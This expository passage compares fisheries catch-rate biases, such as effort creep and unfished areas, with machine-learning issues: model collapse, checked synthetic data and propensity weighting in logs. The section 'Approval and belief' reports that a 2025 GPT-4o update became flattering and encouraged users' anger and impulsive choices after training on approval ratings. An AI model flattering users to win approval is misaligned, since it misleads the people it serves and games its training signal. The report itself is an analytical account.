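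Developers may not be able to train on all their accumulated data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested a setting in which the pool of data grows but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance worsened slowly instead of collapsing. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in the research and concluded that several of the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as throwing away all the real data.

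In Hardt's 2026 analysis, the share of real data can also shrink toward zero without lasting harm, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. If real text makes up half of the first training set, a third of the next, a quarter of the one after and so on, the models still converge on the real distribution. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the first model's error never goes away.

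In this analysis, accumulation slows the correction of the first model's errors. Suppose 10% of new text is real. A developer who trains only on each new batch halves the original error in seven rounds. One who keeps all the old generated text needs about 1,500 rounds, if the original data were the size of one batch. Accumulation preserves the first model's mistakes along with what it got right. Hardt's calculations leave out random sampling, so they can't show the loss of rare phrases. With no real data, the models in this analysis would stay the same.

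Salmon hatcheries are a closer comparison for generated text than overfishing, because copying a document doesn't remove it. Hatcheries release young fish that mix with wild ones, so catches can remain good while the wild population declines. Many hatcheries clip a small fin so that people can tell the two apart, but most generated text has no such mark.

### Checked output and the supply of new writing

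Developers also deliberately train models on model output, with considerable success. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported having its model produce many solutions to reasoning problems and keeping the good ones. It collected about 600,000 examples this way, added 200,000 of other kinds, and used them to train its own model and several smaller ones. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition.

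Checking works because it adds information that the model's unchecked output lacks. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including a correct solution. A reliable checker can find that solution, and the next model can learn from it and ignore the failures. An imperfect checker eventually limits the model, however. In an analysis by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, checked data improved the model at first, but repeated training pulled it toward whatever the checker accepted as correct. Similarly, a net with a wide mesh brings up only large fish, however many small ones there are. Checking suits mathematics and code because a program can check the answer, which is harder to do for advice and fiction.

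Much of the generated text in future training data will arrive without such checks. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially altered about 18% of the text in financial complaints from US consumers and up to 24% in corporate press releases. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated the share at about 30% for new Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, at the end of 2024. These estimates come from statistical detectors, which make mistakes, and the shares are probably higher now. But people choose what to publish and keep, and *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that the closed loops in collapse experiments lack this human selection.

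Language models may also reduce the supply of new human writing. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time.

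The old posts are all still there, but fewer new ones are arriving, so the decline is more like a shortage of young fish than depletion by a large catch. Some of the questions have probably moved to private conversations with chatbots, which the chatbot companies can learn from but the public can't. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no similar drop in Reddit's programming communities and attribute the difference to stronger social ties there.

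The fisheries comparison is most useful for interpreting the quality of the posts that remain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received. Anyone judging the site's health by votes per post would have missed the loss of a quarter of its activity, just as someone tracking catch per haul can miss a decline in fish.

### Approval and belief

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering and was encouraging users' anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

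Before the release, the model did well in most of OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the model.

An approval rate depends on how good the answers are and how readily people approve of them, just as a catch rate depends on how many fish there are and how easily they are caught. Flattery makes people approve more readily, as better sonar raises catchability, so approval can go up while the answers get worse. But a fleet buys sonar to catch fish, and any damage to the index is a side effect. OpenAI was training its model directly on the approval ratings, so training reinforced whatever raised them. Collecting ratings from a random sample of users wouldn't have helped much, because those users might have enjoyed the flattery too. The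 company needed a different measurement, and the expert testers had come closest to providing one.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose a slower loop in which models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. They hypothesize that this entrenches existing opinions, including false ones, and makes people's ideas less varied. They produced such a loop in simulations. They also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in real conversations with GPT models after the release of new versions.

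The drops fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. A new version may attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks, and either could make conversations more alike without changing anyone's beliefs. The simulations show that the loop is possible under their assumptions, but not how strong it is among real people.

Fisheries offer little guidance here because a stock doesn't come to resemble the assessors' estimate of it, whereas people may adopt the opinions that a model attributes to them. A random survey would measure people's opinions accurately, but it couldn't separate the ones they would have held anyway from the ones they took from a model. Comparing users with people who avoid chatbots would help only partly, because non-users talk to users and read what they write. *Technohybridism* notes that this social loop can continue even if nobody retrains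 the model.

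## Adjusting catch rates and reweighting logs

Some corrections for biased records need no new data. A fisheries scientist can adjust old catch rates for changes in boats, gear and fishing locations. A data scientist can give extra weight to the kinds of cases that a model rarely selected. These may be the only methods available for past years, because nobody can now survey the sea as it was in 1985. Both methods depend on assumptions about cases that nobody recorded.

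### Standardizing a catch rate

Standardization usually means fitting a regression to logbook records. A simple version is:

log(catch rate) = year + area + season + vessel + gear + error

The regression estimates an effect for each year, area, boat and so on. Because the catch rate is on a logarithmic scale, these effects multiply. One boat might catch 1.5 times as much as another in the same conditions, and one area might yield half as much as another. The year effects are what remains after accounting for the other factors, and the analyst uses them as the index of abundance. The practice goes back at least to 1957, according to Hoyle and colleagues.

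In Maunder and Punt's example of two fishers, the pooled catch rate fell by a third because the better fisher did less of the fishing. A regression with a term for each fisher compares that fisher's catch rate with their own earlier rate. Neither fisher's rate has changed, so the index correctly stays level. The same method can also adjust for a fleet moving to richer grounds or fishing more in the best months, if the logbooks record where and when each boat fished.

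The analyst has to decide which influences to remove from the catch rates. Warm water might make fish bite more readily, which changes catchability, or it might reduce the number of young fish, which changes abundance. If the analyst treats temperature as an effect on catchability when it actually reduces the number of young fish, the regression removes a real decline from the index. Hoyle and colleagues recommend calculating the index both ways when the right choice isn't clear.

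Adjusting for the species a crew was targeting is riskier. Tuna longliners catch both bigeye and yellowfin, and analysts sometimes infer the target from the mix of species in each catch. Hoyle (2024) warns in *Longline CPUE indices for Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna* that this can flatten the index in tropical waters, because the mix also changes when one species declines.

Suppose four hauls bring up 32, 16, 8 and 4 yellowfin, each with 10 bigeye. An analyst labels the first two as yellowfin fishing and the others as bigeye fishing. Then the yellowfin population halves, and the same hauls bring up 16, 8, 4 and 2. Only the first still counts as yellowfin fishing. A regression of log catch on year and target compares hauls within each group, and in both groups the geometric mean catch of yellowfin falls by 29%. The rest of the 50% decline looks like a change in what the crews were trying to catch.

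Hoyle suspected that the targeting adjustment, among other changes, had made the 2024 index for Indian Ocean yellowfin much more optimistic than the 2021 one. In 2025 the team that produced the index found a coding error that was probably the main cause. Many longline records contain no yellowfin, so the team had used two regressions, one for the chance of catching any and one for the catch rate when there were some. The index should multiply the two results, but the code left out the first. If the share of records with any yellowfin falls from 80% to 40% and those records still show 10 fish per 1,000 hooks, the index should drop from 8 to 4, but with this error it stays at 10.

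Correa, Merino and Urtizberea (2025), in *Re-run of the 2024 Yellowfin Stock Assessment with Revised Longline CPUE*, found that the revised catch rates lowered the estimated probability that the stock was healthy, meaning neither overfished nor being fished too hard, from about 89% to 76%. With catches of 421,000 tonnes a year, the chance that the spawning stock would be below its target in 2033 rose from 1% to 17%. The stock's official status remained "healthy", and the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's *Outcomes of the 28th Session of the Scientific Committee* (2026) extended the catch advice of 421,000 tonnes a year through 2028.

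The corrected index fitted the assessment models worse than the faulty one had, with the typical gap between index and model growing from about 25% to 36%. Someone choosing between the two indices by fit alone would have kept the faulty one. One other check did hint at a problem, because an unexplained trend in the number of young fish appeared in all twelve of the original models and only half of the corrected ones. But the search began because of the disagreement with the 2021 index.

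### When every boat improves

Standardization can't remove a change that affects the whole fleet at once. A catch rate is catchability times abundance, so each year effect contains both:

year effect = log(catchability that year) + log(abundance that year)

If every boat gets better sonar in the same year, catch rates rise everywhere and the gain looks like more fish. When this happens gradually, fisheries scientists call it "effort creep."

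Vessel terms help when new boats replace old ones, but they miss improvements to boats already in the fleet. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024) cites a study of Australian prawn trawlers in which satellite navigation made boats 4% more effective. Adding a plotter, which draws the boat's track on a chart, raised the gain to 7% in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third. The later increases came as skippers learned to use the plotter, so even a complete list of each boat's equipment would have missed them.

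One review that Hoyle cites puts the average growth in fishing power at 3.2% a year. At that rate, a stock can shrink by 47% in 20 years while the catch rate stays level. Another review collected 51 estimates, most of them between 2% and 4%, and found lower rates in longer studies. Its formula gives about 1.3% a year for a study covering a century, enough to hide a 23% decline over 20 years. Researchers may tend to study periods when an important technology arrived, which would make short-term estimates too high. But long studies often leave out upgrades to existing boats, so their estimates may be too low. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* estimates that fishing power grows by 1.4% a year in industrial fleets and 5% in small-scale ones.

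Assessors who can't measure the rate of effort creep have to assume one. Half of the yellowfin models used 0% a year and the other half used 0.5%. Over the 48 years that index covers, 0.5% a year compounds to a 27% gain in fishing power, while 1.4% would nearly double it. The vessel terms should already account for part of the difference. Still, Hoyle thinks 0% is rarely plausible and that ignoring effort creep will usually make a stock look healthier than it is.

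Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022) measured part of this growth in fishing power directly in *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*. They interviewed 39 people about the traps that Norwegian lobster fishers had used since 1928, then fished with old and new designs. The oldest type caught an average of 0.22 lobsters per haul and the newest 0.88, four times as many. The standardized catch rate rose by 8% between 1980 and 2019 before correcting for better traps, but fell by 57% after the correction. The difference implies that fishing power grew by about 2.4% a year, within the usual published range.

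The trap comparison is based on only 157 lobsters, so the exact size of the correction is uncertain. The correction also leaves out echo sounders, satellite navigation and stronger engines, so the true decline was probably steeper than it suggests. This correction couldn't have come from the logbooks, because they didn't record which traps people used. A company can make a similar comparison if it keeps an old version of its product running for a few users after a redesign that makes people click more.

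### Filling in the unfished areas

Even a perfectly adjusted catch rate describes only the places where someone fished. *Folly and fantasy in the analysis of spatial catch rate data* (Walters, 2003) illustrates the problem using a table with a row for each year and a column for each area that boats have ever fished. To follow the whole stock, an analyst needs the average of each complete row, weighted by the size of the areas. Most rows have gaps, and an analyst who calculates any index for the whole stock fills them, knowingly or not.

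In the following example, three areas of equal size start with different catch rates. Boats stop fishing in area C after the first year and in area B after the second.

| Year | Area A | Area B | Area C | Index if gaps get the mean of fished areas | Index if gaps get zero | Index if gaps get the last known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | – | 9 | 6 | 8 |
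| 3 | 12 | – | – | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The same six catch rates can imply that the stock grew by a third, shrank by 56% or shrank by 11%, depending on how the analyst fills the gaps for unfished areas. Averaging only the available figures gives growth of a third, because leaving the gaps out has the same effect as filling them with the average of the fished areas. Filling them this way would be reasonable only if boats chose their areas at random.

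Zero is a better guess for the catch rate in an abandoned area if the boats left because the fish had gone, as the trawlers did when the northern cod crowded together. Walters recommends using zero as a simple defense against hyperstability. The last known value is better if the boats left for another reason, such as the price of fuel, and the fish stayed. The table doesn't show why the boats left.

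A regression also fills the gaps. With terms for year and area, it assumes that catch rates in all areas rise and fall by the same percentage, so it applies the trend in the fished areas to the others. With these six figures, it gives a decline of about 10% by the third year. Hoyle objected to the 2024 yellowfin index partly because it combined the Arabian Sea with the waters to its south in a model that allowed only one trend, although catch rates in the two areas had followed different trends.

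Walters suggests making better guesses by looking at earlier and later catches in the same area, or at neighboring areas if their catch rates usually move together. He adds that water temperature may show where the fish could have been living, and that a survey recording only whether fish are present might be enough to choose between the filling rules.

### The dispute over tuna and billfish

Gaps in the table can also make a decline look worse than it is. In 2003, Ransom Myers and Boris Worm reported in *Nature* that industrial fishing had reduced the world's large predatory fish to about a tenth of their original abundance. Much of their evidence came from the catch rates of Japanese longliners, which caught tuna and billfish such as marlin. Myers and Worm calculated these rates by dividing the total catch in each region by the total number of hooks.

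Walters objected that the fleet had started in a few areas and spread out later. During the 1950s, for example, it gradually moved across the Pacific. Catch rates fell sharply in the first areas before skippers risked going farther, so the early decline reflected only the places they had already fished.

Suppose a fleet fishes one of three equal areas until its catch rate falls from 10 to 2, then moves to the other two and finds a catch rate of 10 in each. An index based only on the first area falls by 80% before the fleet moves. If the analyst fills in the missing earlier rates for the other two areas with the 10 found on arrival, the average across all three areas falls from 10 to 7.3, or 27%.

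Walters filled the gaps in the Japanese data for the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans. He used the average of an area's first three recorded catch rates for the years before boats reached it, and the last recorded rate for the years after they left. The stocks still appeared depleted in all three oceans, but less severely than Myers and Worm had reported. His method assumes that fishing elsewhere hadn't already thinned out an area before the boats arrived. But tuna swim long distances, so some of those first catch rates may have been below the original level, and using them for earlier years would make the decline look too small.

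Kleiber and Maunder (2008), in *Inherent bias in using aggregate CPUE to characterize abundance*, found a separate problem with pooling the catch rates of different species. Suppose there are 100 fish of each of two species, and a season's fishing catches 30% of one and 10% of the other. That leaves 70 and 90 fish, a 20% fall in the total. The expected catch from the same effort falls from 40 to 30, or 25%, because the species that is easier to catch has declined more. They proved that when fishing begins on undisturbed stocks with different catchabilities, the pooled catch rate always falls faster than total abundance at first. Later, the bias can go in either direction.

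Other critics pointed out that Japanese crews had switched from albacore to bigeye, which would lower albacore catch rates even if the stock were stable. Myers and Worm replied that correcting for deeper hooks made the overall decline steeper, and that research surveys in the tropical Pacific showed a fall of 89%. So the criticism doesn't prove that the stocks were healthy. But the objections from Walters and from Kleiber and Maunder apply even if every local catch rate accurately measured the abundance of each species. They show that the pooled catch rate alone couldn't establish a 90% decline.

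### Weighting by the chance of selection

Machine-learning researchers often correct their logs with inverse propensity weighting. They estimate how likely each case was to be logged and give more weight to the less likely ones. If an applicant who got a loan had a one-in-ten chance of getting it, the analyst counts that loan ten times, to represent that applicant and nine similar ones who were refused.

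A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in one group and 400 in another. Its software approves applicants at random, with a 90% chance for each person in the first group and a 10% chance for each person in the second. If everyone received a loan, 90% of the first group and 50% of the second would repay, or 74% overall.

In a typical year, the lender makes 540 loans to the first group and 40 to the second. Borrowers repay 486 and 20 of them, so the log shows a repayment rate of 87%. The weighted estimate is:

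average outcome = (1/n) × sum of (D × Y / p)

Here n is the number of applicants, D is again 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one, Y is now 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not, and p is the chance of approval. The first group contributes 486 / 0.9 = 540 repayments and the second 20 / 0.1 = 200. The total is 740 repayments from 1,000 applicants, or the correct 74%.

The closest practice in fisheries is spatial reweighting. Analysts weight logbook records so that each area's influence stays the same from year to year, however many hauls boats made there. Hoyle recommends this for tuna indices because the distribution of fishing effort changes over time.

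Standardization is more like a model that predicts outcomes from the circumstances of each case. A doubly robust estimator combines such a model with weighting:

average outcome = (1/n) × sum of [m + D × (Y − m) / p]

In this formula, m is the predicted outcome for each applicant. The estimator starts with the predictions for everyone and uses the recorded cases to correct them. Suppose the lender's model correctly predicts that 90% of the first group would repay, but predicts 70% for the second group when the true rate is 50%. The predictions average 82%, or 820 repayments in total. For the 40 loans to the second group, the model predicted 28 repayments, but only 20 were repaid. Dividing that shortfall of 8 by 0.1 gives 80, and subtracting 80 from 820 gives the correct total of 740.

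The estimator is "doubly robust" because it still works if only the predictions or only the probabilities are wrong. In the following table, the errors affect only the second group.

| Assumed chance of approval (true value 10%) | Predicted repayment (true value 50%) | Weighting alone | Predictions alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | 74% | 82% | 74% |
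| 20% | 50% | 64% | 74% | 74% |
| 20% | 70% | 64% | 82% | 78% |

Both methods become imprecise when some cases had only a small chance of selection. With a 10% chance for the second group, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so it would typically be off by about that much. If the chance were 1%, the lender would make about four loans to that group and count each one 100 times, and the standard error would rise to about 14 points. Accurate predictions would lower it to about 10 points, because the weights would then multiply only the model's prediction errors.

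Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the result more stable, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 20, the four loans stand for only 80 of the 400 applicants, and the estimate averages about 58%.

### Cases with no chance of selection

If the lender approves nobody in the second group, there are no loans to count more heavily. This failure of overlap leaves the same gap in the data as an unfished area, and these statistical estimators fill it in the same ways Walters described for fisheries.

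| What fills the gap | Change in the three-area fish stock | Method for the lender | Estimated repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Down 56% | Weighted total divided by all applicants | 54% |
| Mean of recorded cases | Up 33% | Weighted total divided by the sum of the weights | 90% |
| A value from other evidence | Down 11% | Prediction model that assumes 70% for the second group | 82% |

The correct answer is still 74%. The first method treats everyone in the missing group as a defaulter. The second, which analysts often prefer because it is more stable, treats them as if they repaid at the same rate as the approved group. The doubly robust estimator loses one of its two protections because the missing group has no loans with which to correct the prediction model's error, so it gives the same 82% as that model.

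A company may not need overlap for every case, because it often wants to know only how a new decision rule would have performed. This task is called off-policy evaluation. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) gives the usual requirement that the old rule had some chance of choosing anything the new rule might choose. A lender can therefore evaluate a stricter rule that approves only some of the people it already lends to. An assessor who wants to know the size of a whole stock, however, can't leave out the unfished areas.

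### What a platform can know that a fleet can't

Weighting works only if the probabilities are right, and a company that makes its decisions with software can store them. Suppose the lender uses a signal that isn't in the data available for analysis, so that people in the second group who would repay have a 16% chance of approval and those who would default have a 4% chance. The lender still approves 40 of the 400, but now 32 of them repay.

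An analyst who has only the log sees that the lender approved a tenth of the second group, and so counts each of that group's loans ten times. The 32 repaid loans become 320, and the overall estimate is 86%. If the software stored each applicant's actual chance of approval, the analyst can weight by that instead, without knowing what the signal was. The 32 repaid loans then count for 32 / 0.16 = 200, and the estimate is 74%.

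Skippers keep no record of how likely they were to fish in each place, so scientists must infer these probabilities from where the boats went. Some models estimate fish abundance and the boats' choices of location together. A platform can record the probabilities behind its own choices, but it can lose this advantage in at least three ways.

The first is that the system's choices may involve no randomness, as when a lender uses a strict cutoff. *Breaking Determinism* describes the same problem in online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins. Companies often can't add randomness to these auctions without hurting their business, so the paper uses a statistical model of the auction instead.

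*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that all existing estimators for ranked lists "fail drastically" when the old system had no randomness. It instead uses variation in clicks, since different users click different items in the same list, but this provides no data on items that never appeared. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) fills gaps like this with logs from elsewhere, such as other countries or hospitals. This resembles estimating catch rates in an unfished area from those in neighboring areas, and it works only if the places are alike in the relevant ways.

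A company can also plan ahead by adding some randomness to its decisions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if a company knows nothing about the outcomes or the rule it will later want to test, choosing completely at random gives the smallest worst-case error. But this would mean recommending many things people don't want. If the company knows anything about likely outcomes, it can use that to make a better design.

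Users' choices are another obstacle. A platform might show a film to a random half of its 1,000 users, and half of those 500 viewers might like it. If 40% of the people who liked it leave a rating and only 10% of the others do, there will be 100 good ratings and 25 bad ones. The platform knows that everyone had a 50% chance of seeing the film, so it counts every rating twice, but 80% are still good, when the correct figure is 50%. To fix this, the platform would also need to know each viewer's chance of leaving a rating, which it would have to estimate, much as a fisheries scientist has to estimate where skippers will go.

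Finally, several models may act on the same case. On many platforms, one model picks a set of candidates and another decides which of them to show. If a video has a 10% chance of becoming a candidate and then a 50% chance of being shown, its overall chance is 5%, and the analyst should count each view 20 times. If the log stores only the second model's probability, the analyst will count each view only twice. The company can fix this by storing the combined probability, or by rerunning the whole system many times and counting how often the video appears. It can't do this for other companies' models. For example, if a rival bank's model approves the safest borrowers first, many of them will never apply to this lender, and its log won't include them or their chance of applying.

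## Spatial models that include where the boats chose to fish

Walters suggested estimating the catch rate in an unfished area partly from neighboring areas. Spatial models do this automatically. They assume that nearby places have similar densities of fish, and they estimate from the catches how quickly that similarity decreases with distance.

Suppose the average density is 4 tonnes per square kilometer and the density at one haul is 6. If densities five kilometers apart have a correlation of 0.8, the model predicts 4 + 0.8 × (6 − 4), or 5.6 tonnes, for a spot at that distance. At 50 kilometers, where the correlation might be 0.1, it predicts 4.2. Far from any haul, the prediction approaches the average.

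But the average is estimated from the places where people fished. If boats chose places where fish were dense, the estimate is too high, and so are the predictions for parts of the map without data. Statisticians call it preferential sampling when the choice of where to sample depends on the quantity of interest.

Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, measured the effect in simulations. They generated hidden surfaces with an average value of 4 and took 100 samples from each. When the samples favored high values, a standard spatial model's prediction near the center of the map was too high by about 1. When the locations were random, the prediction was about right. When the locations were just as clustered as the ones favoring high values but unrelated to the surface, the predictions were less precise but not biased, so uneven coverage alone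 doesn't cause the bias.

### When an empty patch counts as evidence

Diggle and colleagues proposed a joint model that explains the measurements and their locations together. It has three parts:

1. A hidden surface, S(x), gives the difference between the density at place x and the average, μ. Nearby places have similar values of S.
2. Each observation is Y = μ + S(x) + noise.
3. The expected number of samples per unit of area at x is exp(α + β × S(x)).

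α sets the overall amount of sampling, and β measures how strongly sampling density depends on S. When β is 0, the locations carry no information about S, and the joint model gives the same answer as an ordinary one. When β is 2, a rise of one unit in S makes sampling about 7.4 times as dense. When β is negative, people sampled more where S was low.

Fisheries models usually put S on a logarithmic scale, so the number of boats is proportional to density raised to the power β. A place with twice the density of fish attracts twice as many boats if β is 1, and eight times as many if β is 3.

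An absence of boats can therefore be evidence of low density. Suppose β is 1 and a patch of average density gets four boats a season on average. A patch with a tenth of that density would get 0.4. If boats arrive independently, the chance that none come in a season is about 2% for the average patch and 67% for the poor one. An analyst who thought the two densities equally likely, and then saw no boats, should put the chance that the patch is poor at 97%. If β were 0, both patches would get four boats on average, and the chance would stay at 50%.

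The model estimates β from the places where people fished. If catches are higher where boats are more crowded, β is positive, and the model extends that pattern to the empty patches. To fit the model, Diggle and colleagues simulated many surfaces consistent with the measurements, then gave more weight to those that also made the sampling locations more likely.

Their example with real data shows how hard β can be to estimate. It uses measurements of lead pollution in moss from Galicia, in northern Spain. A 1997 survey of 63 places, with more samples in some areas than others, found an average of 4.7 micrograms per gram. A 2000 survey of 132 places on a nearly regular grid found an average of 2.2. Either pollution had fallen by about half, or the first survey had sampled polluted places more heavily.

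When Diggle and colleagues let the two years have different averages, they estimated β at −2.2, meaning that the 1997 survey had sampled cleaner places more heavily. This surprised them, because the heavily sampled north was more industrial. If they had assumed the same average in both years, they would have concluded that β was positive. The 1997 samples showed less lead in the north than in the south, which supports the negative value. But the 1997 data hardly constrained β on their own, so the model worked well only with the regular survey.

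### How much the correction helps

Researchers who count animals from the air have the same problem as fisheries scientists. One set of simulations used a map of 625 cells and surveyed 50 of them. When the survey moderately favored cells with more animals, an ordinary spatial model typically overestimated the population by 40%, compared with 5% for a joint model. Both models were badly wrong when the preference was extreme. The joint model was less precise than the ordinary one when there was no preference, because it had to estimate an extra quantity.

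The same researchers analyzed counts of bearded seals in the eastern Bering Sea in April 2012. Seals were densest in the north, near one of the main airports for the survey flights. The ordinary model's estimate was 49% higher than the joint model's. After the researchers added data on sea ice, which affects where seals live, the gap shrank to 19%. As Diggle and colleagues had explained, if a recorded factor accounts for both the density and the choice of locations, the model can adjust for it, and the remaining choice of locations is no longer preferential.

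The seal data weren't enough to determine which model was right. With the ice data included, a standard measure of fit supported both models about equally. Averaging the two models gave an estimate 7.5% lower than the ordinary one, with a standard error 79% higher.

In *Accounting for preferential sampling in species distribution models*, Pennino, Paradinas and colleagues (2018) fitted both kinds of model to 77 hauls of blue and red shrimp by nine trawlers off Alicante, Spain, and checked the predictions against an independent survey. The joint model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the survey's catches, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary model's. This is a clear improvement, but the joint model still accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the survey, which took few samples in the area. In the most complete versions of the joint model, the calculation for fishing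 locations did not converge because depth and position carried nearly the same information.

Larger fisheries have far more data. Alglave, Rivot and colleagues (2022), in *Combining scientific survey and commercial catch data to map fish distribution*, simulated 3,000 commercial hauls and 50 survey hauls on a map of 625 cells. A model that ignored the boats' preferences overestimated total biomass by 5% when β was 1 and by 50% when β was 3. The richest areas appeared in the right places whether or not the model included those preferences, and most of the error was in poor areas with few hauls. The joint model may therefore be necessary for setting a quota for the whole stock but unnecessary for protecting the best habitat.

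They then applied the model to three fisheries in the Bay of Biscay. They estimated β at 0.9 for hake, 2.4 for sole and 3.5 for squid, which agreed with what one of them knew about the fleets. The correction made the most difference for squid, especially far offshore. In most cases the results were statistically consistent with a model fitted only to the scientific surveys. This is a fairly weak check, because the surveys had only 49 to 86 hauls a year, few enough to be consistent with a wide range of results.

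The commercial records also looked more detailed than they were. Crews reported their total catch for each day and each large rectangle of sea, and the analysts divided that total evenly among the satellite positions where the boat seemed to be fishing. If a crew fished at two positions and caught everything at one, the data would show half the catch at each. Alglave and colleagues say this is probably one of the main limits of their approach.

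### Trends can survive a biased map

A stock assessment often needs only the trend in abundance, which is easier to estimate than the total. If a model overestimates a stock by 40% every year, its trend is still correct. This may be why ordinary spatial models did better in a study of skipjack tuna, *Impacts of fisheries-dependent spatial sampling patterns on catch-per-unit-effort standardization* (Ducharme-Barth, Grüss and colleagues, 2022). The study simulated 30 years of fishing in the western and central Pacific and scaled every index to the same average before judging it, so a constant error would have canceled out.

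When boats mildly preferred dense areas, the ordinary model's index was about as good as with random sampling. It became much worse only when the preference was strong enough to confine fishing to the core of the stock. In another test, the simulated fleet gradually withdrew toward Japan, and the index remained reliable until the boats covered less than 20% to 40% of the region.

A closure in the same place and season every year harmed the model's results more than one that rotated. Adding sea temperature to the model made the results worse under the fixed closure, which removed the warmest waters from the data for one quarter of each year. The model therefore learned the wrong relationship between temperature and tuna.

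These results are less reassuring for a stock like northern cod, because in the simulations fishing removed no fish and the stock did not contract into a smaller area as it declined. Ducharme-Barth and colleagues warn that even a weak preference for dense areas would probably cause more bias if the stock's range were shrinking.

They also applied the model to more than a million daily catch records from Japanese pole-and-line boats. The index was largely flat from 1972 to 2018 and stayed close to the raw catch rate. They suspect the index may be hyperstable, because the logbooks recorded tonnes per day but not how many schools a crew found or how long it searched. Modelling where the boats fished can't reveal a decline that doesn't show up in the catch rates at any location.

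### Whether fish are present, and how many

Many hauls contain none of the species under study, and crews may consider more than the expected size of the catch when choosing where to fish. A crew with a small quota might want to be sure of finding some sardines but not care how large the school is. *A Zero-Inflated Spatio-Temporal Model for Integrating Fishery-Dependent and Independent Data* (Silva, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two hidden surfaces, one for the chance that fish are present and one for their biomass where they are present. Each surface has its own β, which can change from year to year.

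In simulations, the model made better predictions than models that used only survey data or only fishing data. It was worse at estimating the boats' preferences. When boats strongly favored places with high biomass, its typical estimate of β was 24% to 50% too low. More fishing records made the estimates more consistent but less accurate. For the first simulated year, the typical error grew from 27% with 100 records to 36% with 500. An assessor with a large data set could be confident in an estimate that is far from the true value.

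Silva and colleagues also analyzed sardines off southern Portugal, using 902 survey measurements and 477 records from commercial boats between 2013 and 2018. In every year, the boats favored places with higher biomass. In 2014 and 2017, they also favored places where sardines were more likely to be present, but in 2016 they did the opposite. A negative β can describe that change but doesn't identify its cause, which could be regulations, quotas or a different target species.

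### When boats stay away for other reasons

Boats avoid places because of fuel costs, closures, rough seabeds and habit, as well as a lack of fish. In the earlier example, the analyst was 97% sure that an empty patch was poor. If there is also a one-in-five chance that boats would avoid the patch whatever its fish density, the analyst should be only 77% sure.

Alglave and colleagues allow for this by adding a second hidden surface, η, to the equation for fishing locations:

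log(expected number of boats) = α + β × log(density) + η

Catches help separate density from η in the places where boats fish. If many boats fish a patch but catch little, something other than fish density must attract them, such as a nearby harbor. When no boats fish a patch, either density or η could be low, and the commercial data can't show which. The model can only assume that the patch resembles its neighbors in both respects.

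In the three Bay of Biscay fisheries, η accounted for 25% to 97% of the variation in where boats fished. Adding a similar surface to the simulations made the average squared error of the predicted map about five times as large. It also made survey hauls more useful, because fishing locations were less informative about density.

Closures are especially difficult because they have sharp edges, whereas the model assumes that η varies smoothly. Alglave and colleagues simulated a box, covering about an eighth of the map, that contained fish but no boats. When boats elsewhere preferred dense areas, the joint model slightly underestimated the total biomass. The 50 survey hauls didn't correct this. Only six or seven of them would have been in the box, compared with 3,000 commercial hauls outside it.

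By contrast, an ordinary spatial model treats the absence of boats from such a box as irrelevant. It would do better for waters that a government had closed, and worse for waters that the northern cod had left. An analyst who knows the boundaries of a closure can include them in the model, but there is no published map of where skippers habitually fish.

Economic models replace part of η with measured prices and costs. The usual version assumes that a skipper compares the expected profit from each ground, along with some personal considerations that the analyst can't see. Under a common assumption about those considerations, the share of trips to ground j is:

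share = exp(profit at j / s) / sum of exp(profit / s) over all grounds

The constant s measures how much the unseen considerations matter. Suppose a trip to a nearby ground yields 1 tonne of fish and a trip to a distant one yields 1.5 tonnes. Fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, and fuel costs $500 for the near trip and $1,500 for the far one. Each trip earns $1,500 after fuel, so boats divide evenly between the grounds even though the distant one has more fish.

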